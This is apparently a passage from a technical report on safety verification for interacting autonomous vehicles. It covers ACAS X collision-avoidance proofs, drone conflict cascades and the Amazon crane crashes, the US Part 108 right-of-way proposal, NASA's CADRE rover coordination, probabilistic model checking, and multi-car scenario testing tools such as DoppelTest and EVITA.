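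For a climb advisory, they traced the slowest climb that still counts as obeying. The pilot may take up to a set time to respond, must then accelerate upwards at a minimum rate, and must hold at least the advised climb speed. Let $h_n(t)$ be the height reached on this path after $t$ seconds, $h$ the other aircraft's height (assuming for simplicity that it flies level), $r$ the horizontal distance and $r_v$ the closing speed. The advisory is safe if, at every moment $t$,

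$$|r-r_vt|>500\quad\text{or}\quad h_n(t)-h>100.$$

Any other way of obeying takes the aircraft higher, so the slowest climb is the only path that needs checking.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot keeps level for 5 seconds, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. It gains 100 feet about 5.5 seconds after starting to climb. By then, the distance between the two aircraft has shrunk by about 8,450 feet. With the 500-foot margin added, the advisory is safe only if it comes when they are at least 8,950 feet (2.7 kilometres) apart.

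The researchers proved their safe regions correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover. They then compared these regions with the advisories in a development version of ACAS X at 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They counted a *counterexample* wherever ACAS X gave an advisory outside its safe region even though another advisory would have been safe.

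They found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advisory in force. Most were less serious than they might seem, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. The researchers therefore defined a second kind of region, in which a later advisory can still correct the first. With this definition, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how quickly and how hard the researchers assumed the pilot would respond.

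In one counterexample of the first kind, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet ahead, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they will pass 20 seconds later with the climbing aircraft about 560 feet higher. But the table's advisory is not to climb. If the climbing aircraft levels off at once, the two will pass with only about 30 feet of vertical separation. The ACAS X team had found the same fault independently in simulations and was already correcting it.

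In one of the more serious counterexamples, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly. An immediate climb would work, but the table's advisory is to keep descending. By the time a second advisory can take effect, even the steepest permitted descent would not avoid the other aircraft.

These counts don't measure how dangerous ACAS X is in service. The combinations are grid points in a table, not a sample of real flights, and the proved conditions are stricter than necessary, so some counterexamples pose no threat. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, and the researchers did not check the values interpolated between grid points.

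The most important assumption for interaction is that there is a single intruder that holds its course and vertical speed. An aircraft with its own avoidance system would do neither. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) therefore model the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. They prove conditions under which the protected aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

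Proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem as a test case for transferring a proof to a rewritten version of the same model, rather than redoing it from scratch.

### The version for small drones

ACAS sXu, the family's version for small drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, which is useful to a drone flying in the narrow layer between rooftops and crewed traffic. It can use position data from several kinds of sensor, on the drone or on the ground, and the drone can follow its advisories without waiting for a pilot.

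Two small drones can also safely pass much closer to each other than two airliners can, though they still have to keep well away from helicopters. Researchers have proposed counting a near-collision when two small drones come within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. A drone that kept 500 feet from every other drone would spend much of a busy day avoiding traffic that posed no danger.

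How two drones would agree on directions is less settled. They can't use the airliners' transponder messages, so they need another link. GAO reports that the FAA asked in 2023 which link drones should use and whether to require one. It also reports that adapting ACAS for such flights is still in its early stages. The small-drone version is for aircraft of up to 55 pounds, but Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs just under 80 pounds empty, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Jeannin and colleagues' proof covers only vertical advisories, so it doesn't apply to the small-drone version.

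### When one manoeuvre causes the next conflict

A drone that turns to avoid another enters airspace that it did not reserve. It may meet a third drone there, which has to turn as well. Air-traffic researchers call this the *domino effect*. To measure it, they simulate the same flights twice, first with avoidance switched off, so that the drones fly through one another, and then with it switched on. They count the conflicts in each run, meaning the pairs of drones on course to come too close, and calculate

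$$D=\frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N_{\text{off}}}-1.$$

If $D$ is 0.25, avoidance has raised the number of conflicts by 25%. $D$ is negative when manoeuvres remove more conflicts than they create.

A simple model illustrates how $D$ grows with traffic. Suppose the manoeuvres that resolve one conflict sweep through an extra area $A$, in air that holds $\rho$ drones per square kilometre. They cause $k=\rho A$ new conflicts on average, each of which causes $k$ more, and so on. As long as $k$ is below 1, the total is

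$$N_{\text{on}}=N_{\text{off}}\,(1+k+k^2+\dots)=\frac{N_{\text{off}}}{1-k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{k}{1-k}.$$

The original conflicts also increase, roughly with the square of the traffic, because they depend on the number of pairs. The table uses an invented $A$ of 0.05 square kilometres and starts from one original conflict an hour.

| Drones per km² | Original conflicts per hour | $D$ | Total per hour |
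|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| 16 | 256 | 400% | 1,280 |

At 20 drones per square kilometre, each conflict causes another on average, so the chain of conflicts no longer dies out. Real traffic could reach that point at a lower density, because routes converge on depots, or at a higher one, if drones choose small manoeuvres that keep clear of other traffic. Developers should therefore measure $D$ at the density they plan for and at higher ones, since they would learn almost nothing about it from a trial in quiet airspace.

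Amazon flies nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Its goal is 500 million a year by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. That is about 230 times the current rate. If all of that growth were in the same airspace, conflicts between drones would increase more than 50,000-fold, because they scale with the square of traffic. Expansion to new cities will spread the traffic out, but the safety record of today's flights would still be weak evidence of how safe flights will be in 2030.

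### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has published factual findings. NTSB Reports, an independent site that reproduces the board's records, has separate records of the first strike (NTSB Reports, 2025) and the second (NTSB Reports, 2025).

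| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane's boom |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves on the same headings |
| 09:58 | It hits the crane |

The drones hit the crane separately. The second took off about seven minutes after the first had crashed. Both had a planned height of about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the top of the crane was at 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. The records contain no explanation for the difference.

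Amazon said it was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had added visual inspections for obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The investigators' records give no probable cause, so they neither confirm nor refute Amazon's claim about the drones. If everything did work as designed, the design relied on a morning scan, with the next due around midday, to detect an obstacle that people can put up in half an hour.

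Two drones with the same map, sensors and morning scan can miss a crane for the same reason. If their misses were independent and each missed the crane once in 1,000 flights, both would miss it once in a million. With a shared blind spot, a miss by the first makes a miss by the second very likely. Strategic deconfliction could not have helped, because nobody had filed a plan for the crane.

The loss of the first drone was a warning, but it did not stop the second. An operator could suspend a route whenever a drone disappears on it and resume flights only once someone knows why. Sometimes the cause would be only a faulty radio, so some customers would wait unnecessarily.

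Drones may also share a difficulty in detecting thin cables. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, rose into a fibre-optic line after delivering a parcel, then crashed onto a garage. An MK30 had earlier clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and the NTSB chose not to investigate, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The head of Airspace Link, a company that coordinates drone traffic, including Amazon's, told WXYZ that some low-altitude locations aren't mapped well enough and suggested more onboard detection.

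A single set-up error can also affect a whole fleet. At a 2024 drone show in Orlando, Florida, the flight area was 59 feet out of position, which brought the display closer to the crowd. The pilot had not updated the drones' virtual boundary and continued after losing control of 43 of them. One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports these findings from the NTSB's final report. The company now requires a second certified pilot and an independent check of the settings.

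### Who gives way under Part 108

US drone operators currently need case-by-case permission from the FAA to fly beyond their own sight, and small drones must give way to all other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version was due by 7 December 2026. In the days before that deadline, it was still with the White House's regulatory review office, which had received it on 10 July, according to AVweb.

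The most disputed part would reverse the right of way. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that drones under Part 108 would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft is

- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative,
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports (classes B and C),
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
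- over an area in the highest category of population density.

A glider with no electrical system would therefore have to give way to a delivery drone over farmland, and its pilot might struggle to do so. If the two close at 50 metres per second and the pilot first spots the drone at 400 metres (invented figures), the pilot has eight seconds to recognise it and turn. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only in class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, avoiding a collision might depend entirely on the glider pilot seeing the drone in time.

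More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments addressed right of way. Critics objected that rules that change from place to place would confuse pilots, and they doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. Others thought the detection requirement was too expensive for an unproven benefit. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in early 2026 and asked about cheap portable beacons.

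Many commenters wanted such beacons or ADS-B in all low-flying aircraft, and some considered this the only workable way to prevent collisions. A smaller group thought that drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay for detection instead. GAO described tests showing that a portable beacon's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure can each weaken the signal. Some pilots also dislike being trackable. Aircraft on police or defence missions may have permission to switch off their broadcasts, a problem the FAA raised about an earlier version of the idea.

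GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, and expects the first parts of that system around 2035. GAO found that the agency had not said who would develop the two-way communication this needs, or by when, and recommended that it specify both. The Department of Transportation agreed.

The European Union settled some of these questions earlier with its U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023. They let each country designate airspace where drones must use certified service providers. A provider must authorise every flight before take-off, and flights of equal priority get space in the order in which they applied. Crewed aircraft that enter this airspace without an air traffic control service must make themselves electronically visible. A glider that does not broadcast its position must therefore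 carry a beacon or stay out, whereas the American proposal would let it in but remove its priority. Each country decides whether to require conformance monitoring. According to *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, an analysis by the consultancy TTP, Part 108 would bring the United States closer to the European model.

### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

Engineers also disagree about how much to rely on each layer. Planning ahead resolves conflicts while the drones are still on the ground, so it avoids manoeuvres that could set off further conflicts. But it reserves far more space than the drones occupy, and it fails when something without a plan appears. Avoidance in flight responds to where aircraft are and could let many more drones through a crossing. But every drone needs good sensors or a link to the others, and the domino effect of manoeuvres causing new conflicts gets worse in heavy traffic,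 when the extra capacity would be most useful.

The FAA has studied direct links between aircraft, which could reduce the domino effect by letting drones coordinate their manoeuvres. According to GAO, the drone industry considers these links critical for flights beyond the operator's sight, but the FAA has no long-term plan for them and is leaving the industry to determine what it needs. If companies choose different links, their drones may be unable to coordinate with one another.

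Planning flights in advance is the safer main way to keep drones apart from one another as long as there is enough airspace, and in-flight avoidance should handle the conflicts that planning misses. An operator can test this division by simulating a busy day with avoidance switched off, then checking whether the drones' sensors would have detected the aircraft in each remaining conflict in time. Drones can exchange plans and warnings within seconds, whereas a radio message to Mars takes minutes.

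## Coordinating exploration robots when contact is slow or lost

A radio signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. An operator therefore sees a rover heading for a hazard minutes late, and a command to stop takes just as long to arrive. If the rover gets stuck, nobody can go and free it. Hills and crater walls can block its radio signals, and it often drives over ground that nobody has seen up close.

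In other ways, exploration is easier than traffic. The robots are few and usually have one owner, who can avoid a standoff like the one in Austin by giving them all the same conventions. A robot that is unsure can generally stop without blocking a fire engine. If something goes wrong, the main loss is usually the mission, but underground, trapped people may depend on robots to find them.

### A rover and a helicopter on Mars

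Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, which made 72 flights between April 2021 and January 2024, when it damaged its rotor blades. People on Earth planned the movements of both vehicles in advance and kept them apart. During the first flight, the rover was parked about 64 metres away. Neither vehicle had to respond to what the other did, so there was hardly any interaction to verify.

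The helicopter could communicate with Earth only through the rover. They lost contact on 26 April 2023, when a hill came between them as the helicopter was landing, and regained it 63 days later, when the rover came over the hill. The team had expected a gap, and the helicopter could wait on the ground, but two robots that had to agree on something every few minutes could not have kept working without contact.

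Waiting for instructions also wastes time. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that when people on Earth plan Perseverance's activities, the rover is idle for up to 28% of the time. Since 2023 it has had an onboard planner that can reschedule its activities. That planner has complete information about the one vehicle it controls, but a planner for several robots may not have complete information about them all.

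### Three rovers and an elected leader

NASA's CADRE mission (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) will send three small rovers and a base station to Reiner Gamma, a region on the near side of the Moon. If the mission succeeds, NASA will have operated several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous system for the first time, according to Kanjumba.

CADRE has not flown yet, so all its results come from Earth. The rovers will travel on IM-3, a lander mission by Intuitive Machines. Kanjumba expected it to launch in late 2026, but the launch schedule on NASA's *Moon Base* page now lists early 2027. In November, Intuitive Machines' chief executive spoke of March or April, according to Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3*.

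Kanjumba argues that lunar work will not easily grow into an industry if people must constantly supervise it from Earth. Delay is a lesser reason for making the rovers autonomous, because a signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds.

The rovers choose a leader, which plans for the whole team. Every ten seconds, the four robots exchange short messages that link them into a tree, a network with exactly one route between any two members. The robot at the root collects the others' battery charge and temperature readings, and appoints the robot furthest from its limits as leader. The current leader gets some extra weight so that the role doesn't switch constantly. Another robot keeps a copy of the leader's information. Rabideau and colleagues say that if the leader fails, planning resumes within ten seconds.

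Heat and battery charge matter because the rovers are so small. Around lunar noon they can drive for only a few minutes before their processors reach the 65-degree limit. They therefore shut down every half-hour to cool and recharge, and elect a leader again when they wake, as JPL's *NASA's Trio of Mini Rovers Will Team Up to Explore the Moon* explains. (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built them.)

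The mission has two experiments, which need very different amounts of coordination. In the first, the rovers explore an area. The leader assigns each rover a part of the unknown ground and later merges their maps. If one rover can't drive, the others carry on. In the second, the rovers drive in formation to map the subsurface with radar. The leader gives each rover a corridor with set times, and as long as all three stay in their corridors, the distances between them stay within the limits the radar needs. If one rover leaves its corridor, the others must stop.

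### What happens when messages are late

Rabideau and colleagues designed the system so that most late messages waste time without creating danger. The leader may have outdated information about a rover and assign it a drive when its battery is too low. The rover checks each task against its own sensors before starting and refuses any that would break its limits.

Formation driving has no such safeguard, because a rover can't sense that another one has stopped. The rover that fails has to send a message to the leader, which then has to alert the rest. If those messages are late, the other rovers keep driving. At a hypothetical speed of 5 centimetres per second, a rover would travel half a metre during a ten-second delay. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suspect that no design can remove it while messages can be late. They cut the stop message to a single task number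 to give it the best chance of getting through.

A ridge could also divide the team. In *Lunar Leader*, Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024) let each part elect its own leader and continue, although many election methods would treat the split as a failure. Each leader might then divide the unexplored ground among only the rovers it can reach, and both could send a rover to the same place. Mapping the same place twice does little harm, but two rovers in one narrow passage could end the mission. An assessor should therefore test the team while it is split and again as it reunites.

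Albee and colleagues tested the leader election with four simulated robots running the mission's flight software. They disconnected robots one at a time and then reconnected some. Each time, the healthiest robot still in contact became leader. The method assumes that messages between connected robots arrive in order and that the robots' clocks differ by no more than a known amount. When a message goes missing during an election, the robots wait for the next round.

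To test the planner, Rabideau and colleagues made a table of six tasks, such as sharing maps or driving in formation, and the ways each could go: normally, late to start, late to finish, early to finish, or failed. They simulated every combination that could occur and found several bugs. Development rovers then drove outdoors at JPL, among rocks and at night, exploring areas of up to 22 by 13 metres. The rovers that will fly to the Moon ran the software for more than nine hours in a clean room while standing still. The flight hardware included all four robots, whereas the outdoor tests used three. Neither the outdoor tests nor the clean-room test reproduced the effect of disturbed lunar soil on radio, which Rabideau and colleagues give as a reason to expect unreliable links.

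### Searching underground

The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested robot teams in tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. The final took place in a former limestone mine in Kentucky in September 2021. Teams had an hour to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors, and each team could have one person supervise its robots. Teams scored for an object only if they reported its position to within five metres.

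Rock blocks radio signals after a few bends, so robots dropped small relays as they went. Beyond the last relay they explored on their own, then came back into range to deliver their maps and finds. Robots could also exchange maps when they met, so one could carry another's results towards the entrance. The top two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 of a possible 40 points, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreak.

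Each robot had to divide its time between searching and reporting. A robot that goes deeper may find another survivor, but if it breaks down out of contact, rescuers won't learn what it has already found. A competition team would only lose points, but rescuers in a real mine might search the wrong tunnel. A safety argument should therefore include a limit on how long a robot may stay out of contact.

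### Why no number of messages guarantees agreement

Suppose two rovers must start a manoeuvre together or not at all, and the radio may lose any message. The first sends "start at noon", but can't know whether the message arrived. The second confirms it, but can't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on.

More confirmations can't guarantee agreement if any message might be lost. Suppose some exchange of messages could, and take the shortest. It must work even if its last message is lost, so the exchange without that message would also work. But that exchange is shorter, which is a contradiction. Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*, after two generals who must attack at the same time.

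Engineers can still keep robots apart, even though the result rules out guaranteed joint action. If a rover is programmed to stay out of a passage until it receives permission, a lost message can't cause it to enter early. However, it may wait a long time. Since engineers can't guarantee both safety and progress over a bad link, they need to calculate how often a given rule will fail.

### Calculating the chance of failure

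*Probabilistic model checking* does this calculation on a simplified model. The engineer lists the *states* the system can be in, such as "both rovers outside the passage", and the *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step. A program then works out, for example, the chance that both rovers are in the passage at some point in the next 1,000 steps.

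Write $x_k(s)$ for the chance of reaching the bad state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is the bad state. For any other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,x_{k-1}(s').$$

The program starts at $k=0$ and repeats the sum. This calculation includes every possible history, even very rare ones, whereas a simulation would sample only some of them.

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, University of Glasgow, 2016) illustrates the method with a single drone. The drone searches an arena for objects, carries each one to a deposit site and returns to base when its battery is low. Each state in the model records the drone's position, its battery charge, the time, the number of objects still to find, what the drone is doing, and where it should resume an interrupted search. In each square of the arena, the drone has a fixed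 chance of finding an object. Small, detailed simulations of single actions, such as positioning the drone above an object, supplied the times and probabilities.

With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. PRISM, a widely used program for this kind of analysis, took about 8 minutes to build the model and 5 to 14 minutes to compute each answer. Simulating the mission 10,000 times would have taken more than two weeks.

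| Outcome of the mission | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The drone deposits every object in time | 67.9% | 76.1% |
| It searches the arena but misses some objects | 18.1% | 26.2% |
| It makes an emergency landing | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Each outcome has two figures because the model uses whole numbers for time. Hoffmann and colleagues let each duration round either up or down and had PRISM find the most and least favourable combinations. The range covers only this rounding, not an error in the drone's chance of finding an object. Hoffmann and colleagues had also not yet proved that results from the model carry over to the detailed simulation.

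Adding robots makes the model grow very quickly. Two such drones could have up to 13.5 quadrillion joint states, because each state of one can occur with each state of the other. Engineers therefore use coarser models for teams. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists several, including one of a swarm in which three robots are needed to carry each object. A swarm model can record only the number of robots doing each task, but it then can't show whether two particular robots are in the same passage.

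### Two rovers and one passage

In a simple model with invented figures, there is a 5% chance in each interval that two rovers both want to enter the same narrow passage. Each announces its claim by radio, and each message has a 10% chance of being lost. A rover that receives the other's claim stays out, so if both claims arrive, both rovers wait and try again later.

Both enter only if both messages are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of this in any interval is

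$$p=0.05\times0.1\times0.1=0.0005.$$

With one ordinary state and one bad state, the sum above reduces to $x_k=1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 39% over 1,000 intervals.

If a ridge causes the losses, so that neither message arrives in 10% of intervals, then $p=0.05\times0.1=0.005$, and the chance of a double entry over 1,000 intervals is 99.3%. The share of messages lost is 10% in both cases, so an engineer who measured only that share could not tell them apart.

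That calculation assumes each interval is independent of the others, but a ridge that comes between two rovers usually blocks contact for many intervals in a row. Suppose blockages last 100 intervals on average and the clear periods between them average 900. The model now needs one state for "blocked" and another for "clear".

| How messages fail | Average number of double entries | Chance of at least one |
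|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5 | 39% |
| Together, with a fresh draw in each interval | 5 | 99.3% |
| Together, for 100 intervals at a time on average | 5 | 63% |

In the last row, more than a third of missions have no double entry, while the others tend to have several in quick succession. The averages assume that the rovers survive and carry on. A field trial that happened to be on open ground would record no failures and provide little evidence about the mission.

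A better radio helps much less when both messages tend to be lost together. If losses are independent, the loss rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.4% to keep the chance of a double entry below 1%. But if a ridge blocks both messages at once, it could do so in no more than 0.02% of intervals to meet the same limit.

The rule for settling claims matters as much as the radio. Suppose the designers give rover 1 priority, so that it enters regardless of what it receives. This avoids the waiting when both claims arrive, but safety now depends on a single message from rover 1 to rover 2. Even with independent losses, $p$ rises to 0.005 and the chance over 1,000 intervals rises to 99.3%.

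Asking for permission is safer. A rover enters the passage only after the other has agreed to stay out until told that the passage is clear. If both ask at once, rover 2 gives way. Lost messages can then delay the rovers but never let both enter. If losses are independent, a request and its answer both get through 81% of the time, so a rover needs about 1.2 attempts on average. But if a rover breaks down in the passage and can't report it, the other will wait forever. A time limit would let the second rover enter, but it might then hit the first. On a mission that lasts one lunar day, the designers might accept a long wait and send the second rover elsewhere.

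### What verification of robot teams leaves out

The passage model assumes that each rover's software follows its rule, which has to be checked separately. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) make this check manageable by leaving out the physical world. They prove that the software never chooses an action it believes to be bad, whatever combination of information its sensors deliver. They don't try to prove that nothing bad will ever happen. Engineers can check each robot on its own and then combine the results into a proof about the team, using assumptions and guarantees much like those for cars.

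Both rovers in the passage could pass such a check. Each enters because it has received no claim and believes the passage is free. The proof about their beliefs is correct, but the rovers still meet. A safety argument for the team therefore also needs evidence that the beliefs are accurate often enough, which the probability model provides. The two methods cover different failures, since a model of lost messages will not reveal a programming error in the rule for giving way.

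Learned components make both kinds of evidence harder to obtain. CADRE's planner follows a written procedure, scheduling tasks in order of priority and rejecting any that would break a limit, so an engineer can trace why it chose a drive. If software that had learned from examples chose the drives instead, the engineer would have no such procedure to check. As with cars, a simpler, verified program could supervise the learned part, rejecting any drive into another rover's ground. It would also have to allow enough drives for the team to explore.

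Learned software can misinterpret images. A model such as Hoffmann and colleagues' can include the software's error rate as a transition probability, but engineers have to measure that rate, and images from a test yard may not resemble those from the Moon. Engineers can calculate the mission's risk for a range of error rates and find the rate at which it becomes too high. They should also allow for robots sharing a blind spot, as the two drones that hit the crane did.

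If a robot keeps learning after launch, its earlier verification may no longer apply. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should assess how much its changes have weakened the original evidence and warn its users. More ambitiously, it could run new simulations and update its own verification, though someone would then have to verify the software that does so. A robot out of contact can't warn anyone in time, so for now it's safer to stop the learning before launch and treat any later update as a new design.

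Rabideau and colleagues (2025) could list CADRE's tasks before testing them, and Li and colleagues (2026) could list the yielding rules of their warehouse robots. Nobody can make such a list for a learned planner, because it may respond to a teammate's behaviour in ways its designers never considered.

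## Testing several vehicles together

Engineers can search for situations in which a planner fails even if they can't list everything it might do. To test several vehicles together, they choose which designs to combine, define an interaction in terms that software can measure, and run a program that searches for failures. They then reproduce each failure with as few vehicles as possible and decide which design has to change. The steps are the same for drones and robots, although most of the examples below come from simulated cars.

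### Choosing the combinations

If there are $n$ designs and a group contains $k$ vehicles, with repeats allowed, the number of different groups is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}.$$

The table applies this to the 26 companies with Californian test permits, counting one design for each.

| Vehicles in the group | Possible groups | Groups to test again after one design changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 351 | 26 |
| 3 | 3,276 | 351 |
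| 4 | 23,751 | 3,276 |

The 26 designs form 351 possible pairs, including 26 pairs of vehicles of the same design. When order matters, as in a line of braking cars, the number of possible groups of three rises to 17,576.

Suppose each group of three vehicles needs 500 simulated scenarios of 47 seconds each. One computer would take about two and a half years to run the scenarios for every group, so a company with a few hundred computers could finish in days. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than computing, because nobody can simulate a competitor's car without its software. A neutral laboratory could run sealed copies of each company's software.

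Engineers can also start with the designs that already share streets. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla cars in Austin can form only 6 pairs and 10 groups of three, counting those that repeat a design. Testing could then extend to all 26 designs. A group of five cars contains ten pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen groups could include every pair of different designs. But two cars in the same simulation may never come near each other, so engineers also have to measure whether they interacted.

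### Copies of one driving system

DoppelTest, a program from 2023, fills a simulated street with copies of the software under test. Huai, Chen and colleagues wanted to find failures that a developer could fix, as they explain in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. For comparison, they put one copy of Baidu's driving software, Apollo 7.0, among scripted cars that drove at constant speed and ignored everyone else. In 240 hours, this produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions. The researchers checked them all and judged the scripted car at fault every time. In 1,097 of them, it had rear-ended the Apollo car.

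In the same time, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with a collision or a broken rule. In 42 of these, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The researchers attributed the other 123 to Apollo.

| What Apollo did wrong | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reacted late when another road user changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled past a stop sign without quite stopping | 33 |
| Kept its plan when something moved slowly into its path | 19 |
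| Predicted another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Used the oncoming lane to overtake and returned unsafely | 9 |
| Stopped on the line for a red light, then drove on | 5 |
| Went ahead at a junction when it should have yielded | 2 |
| Found no route where one existed | 2 |

The failures at stop signs, at red lights and in finding a route account for 40 of the 123, and an engineer could have found those with a single car. The clearest case of interaction involved three cars. One pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped car, then halted on the centre line to let an oncoming car through. The oncoming car treated it as an obstacle, tried to go around it and also halted. The first car then continued back to its own lane, but the car it had been passing had set off at 10 metres per second, and the two collided. Huai and colleagues note that two copies are enough to produce every type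 of failure in the table, but this sequence needed all three cars.

The DoppelTest paper also argues that when every vehicle runs the same software, any collision between them must expose a fault in that software. The argument doesn't extend to mixed traffic, where two cars can collide although neither is defective by itself, as cars A and B did in the earlier braking example. DoppelTest also gave each car the exact positions of the others, so its results don't cover sensing errors.

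### Measuring an interaction

DoppelTest favours scenarios in which road users come close together, take crossing paths, make many different decisions and break rules. Cavaleri and colleagues object that a search for broken rules keeps finding the same faults. Their program, EVITA, looks for many different interactions instead.

EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby probably caused the change. With Apollo, this is fairly simple, because the planning software sends a message that gives the reason for a new plan and identifies the vehicle, sign or signal responsible. FrenetiX, a research planner, makes a new plan at every step whether it needs one or not. EVITA therefore compares each plan with the one before it, adding up the distances between the positions they give for the same moments:

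$$E=\sum_{t}\left\lVert p_{\text{new}}(t)-p_{\text{old}}(t)\right\rVert.$$

If $E$ exceeds a threshold, the car has replanned. In an invented example, a plan covers 20 moments. A small steering correction that moves each position by 2 centimetres gives an $E$ of 0.4 metres. A swerve that moves the path steadily further to one side, reaching 3.5 metres at the end, gives an $E$ of about 37 metres.

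EVITA then checks whether another vehicle was close enough to explain the change. If not, it treats the new plan as routine. A nearby vehicle may not have caused the change, so the count includes some false interactions. Cavaleri and colleagues inspected a sample and judged the effect negligible.

This definition covers only half of a feedback loop. It includes a car that brakes for a red light and one that swerves around another car that never responds. To find true feedback, an engineer could count how often car A replans because of car B and B then replans because of A within a few seconds. Apollo's messages already contain the data needed for this count. For drones, a turn away from the planned route could serve as the change of plan.

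To measure variety, EVITA draws an *interaction map*, a grid that shows how far the end of the plan moved forwards or backwards and to the left or right. Each direction has ten bands and one more for extreme cases. For example, a car might expect to be 40 metres further on in the same lane. After a neighbouring vehicle cuts in, it plans to be 36 metres further on and one lane to the left, so EVITA marks a cell for "backwards and left". The number of marked cells measures *interaction coverage*, and an empty cell represents a reaction that the tests have not yet provoked.

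The map doesn't record the speed or the road layout, so a gentle adjustment on an empty road can mark the same cell as a near miss at a junction. It also combines all the cars in a test. If the cars have several designs, the engineer should keep a separate map for each design's reactions to each design it can meet, including its own copies. For 26 designs, that would mean 676 maps. Otherwise, one pair of designs that often react to each other could fill the map even if other pairs never did.

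### An evolutionary search

Search is a common way to generate difficult scenarios. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviews 16 papers on this subject. Eight mainly use search or constraints, and the rest use reinforcement learning, generative models or deliberate disturbances.

EVITA uses an *evolutionary search*, which improves scenarios over many rounds, roughly as a breeder improves plants. It begins with ten random scenarios, each with two to eight cars for FrenetiX or two to five for Apollo. A scenario specifies each car's start and destination and the timing of any traffic lights. After running each scenario, EVITA scores it on how many interactions occurred, how much they differed from those in earlier scenarios, and how few cars were involved. It gives priority to scenarios that no other scenario beats on all three.

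EVITA then makes new scenarios from the best ones. It may move a car by up to 50 metres, change its destination lane, add or remove a car, or swap cars between two scenarios. It rejects impossible results, such as two cars starting in the same place, and repeats the process until it reaches its time limit.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest on six road networks, running each experiment ten times. FrenetiX drove on five of them, two suburban and three on US Highway 101. EVITA produced more interactions and more distinct collisions than DoppelTest on all five. Collisions count as distinct if they differ in point of impact, relative speed or angle. EVITA also used fewer cars in most scenarios, which makes failures easier to diagnose.

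With Apollo driving on the Sunnyvale street that DoppelTest's creators had used, EVITA found 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct, while DoppelTest found 30, 4 of them distinct. DoppelTest provoked about as many interactions as EVITA, and slightly more varied ones, yet found fewer distinct collisions. This weakens the paper's conclusion that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions.

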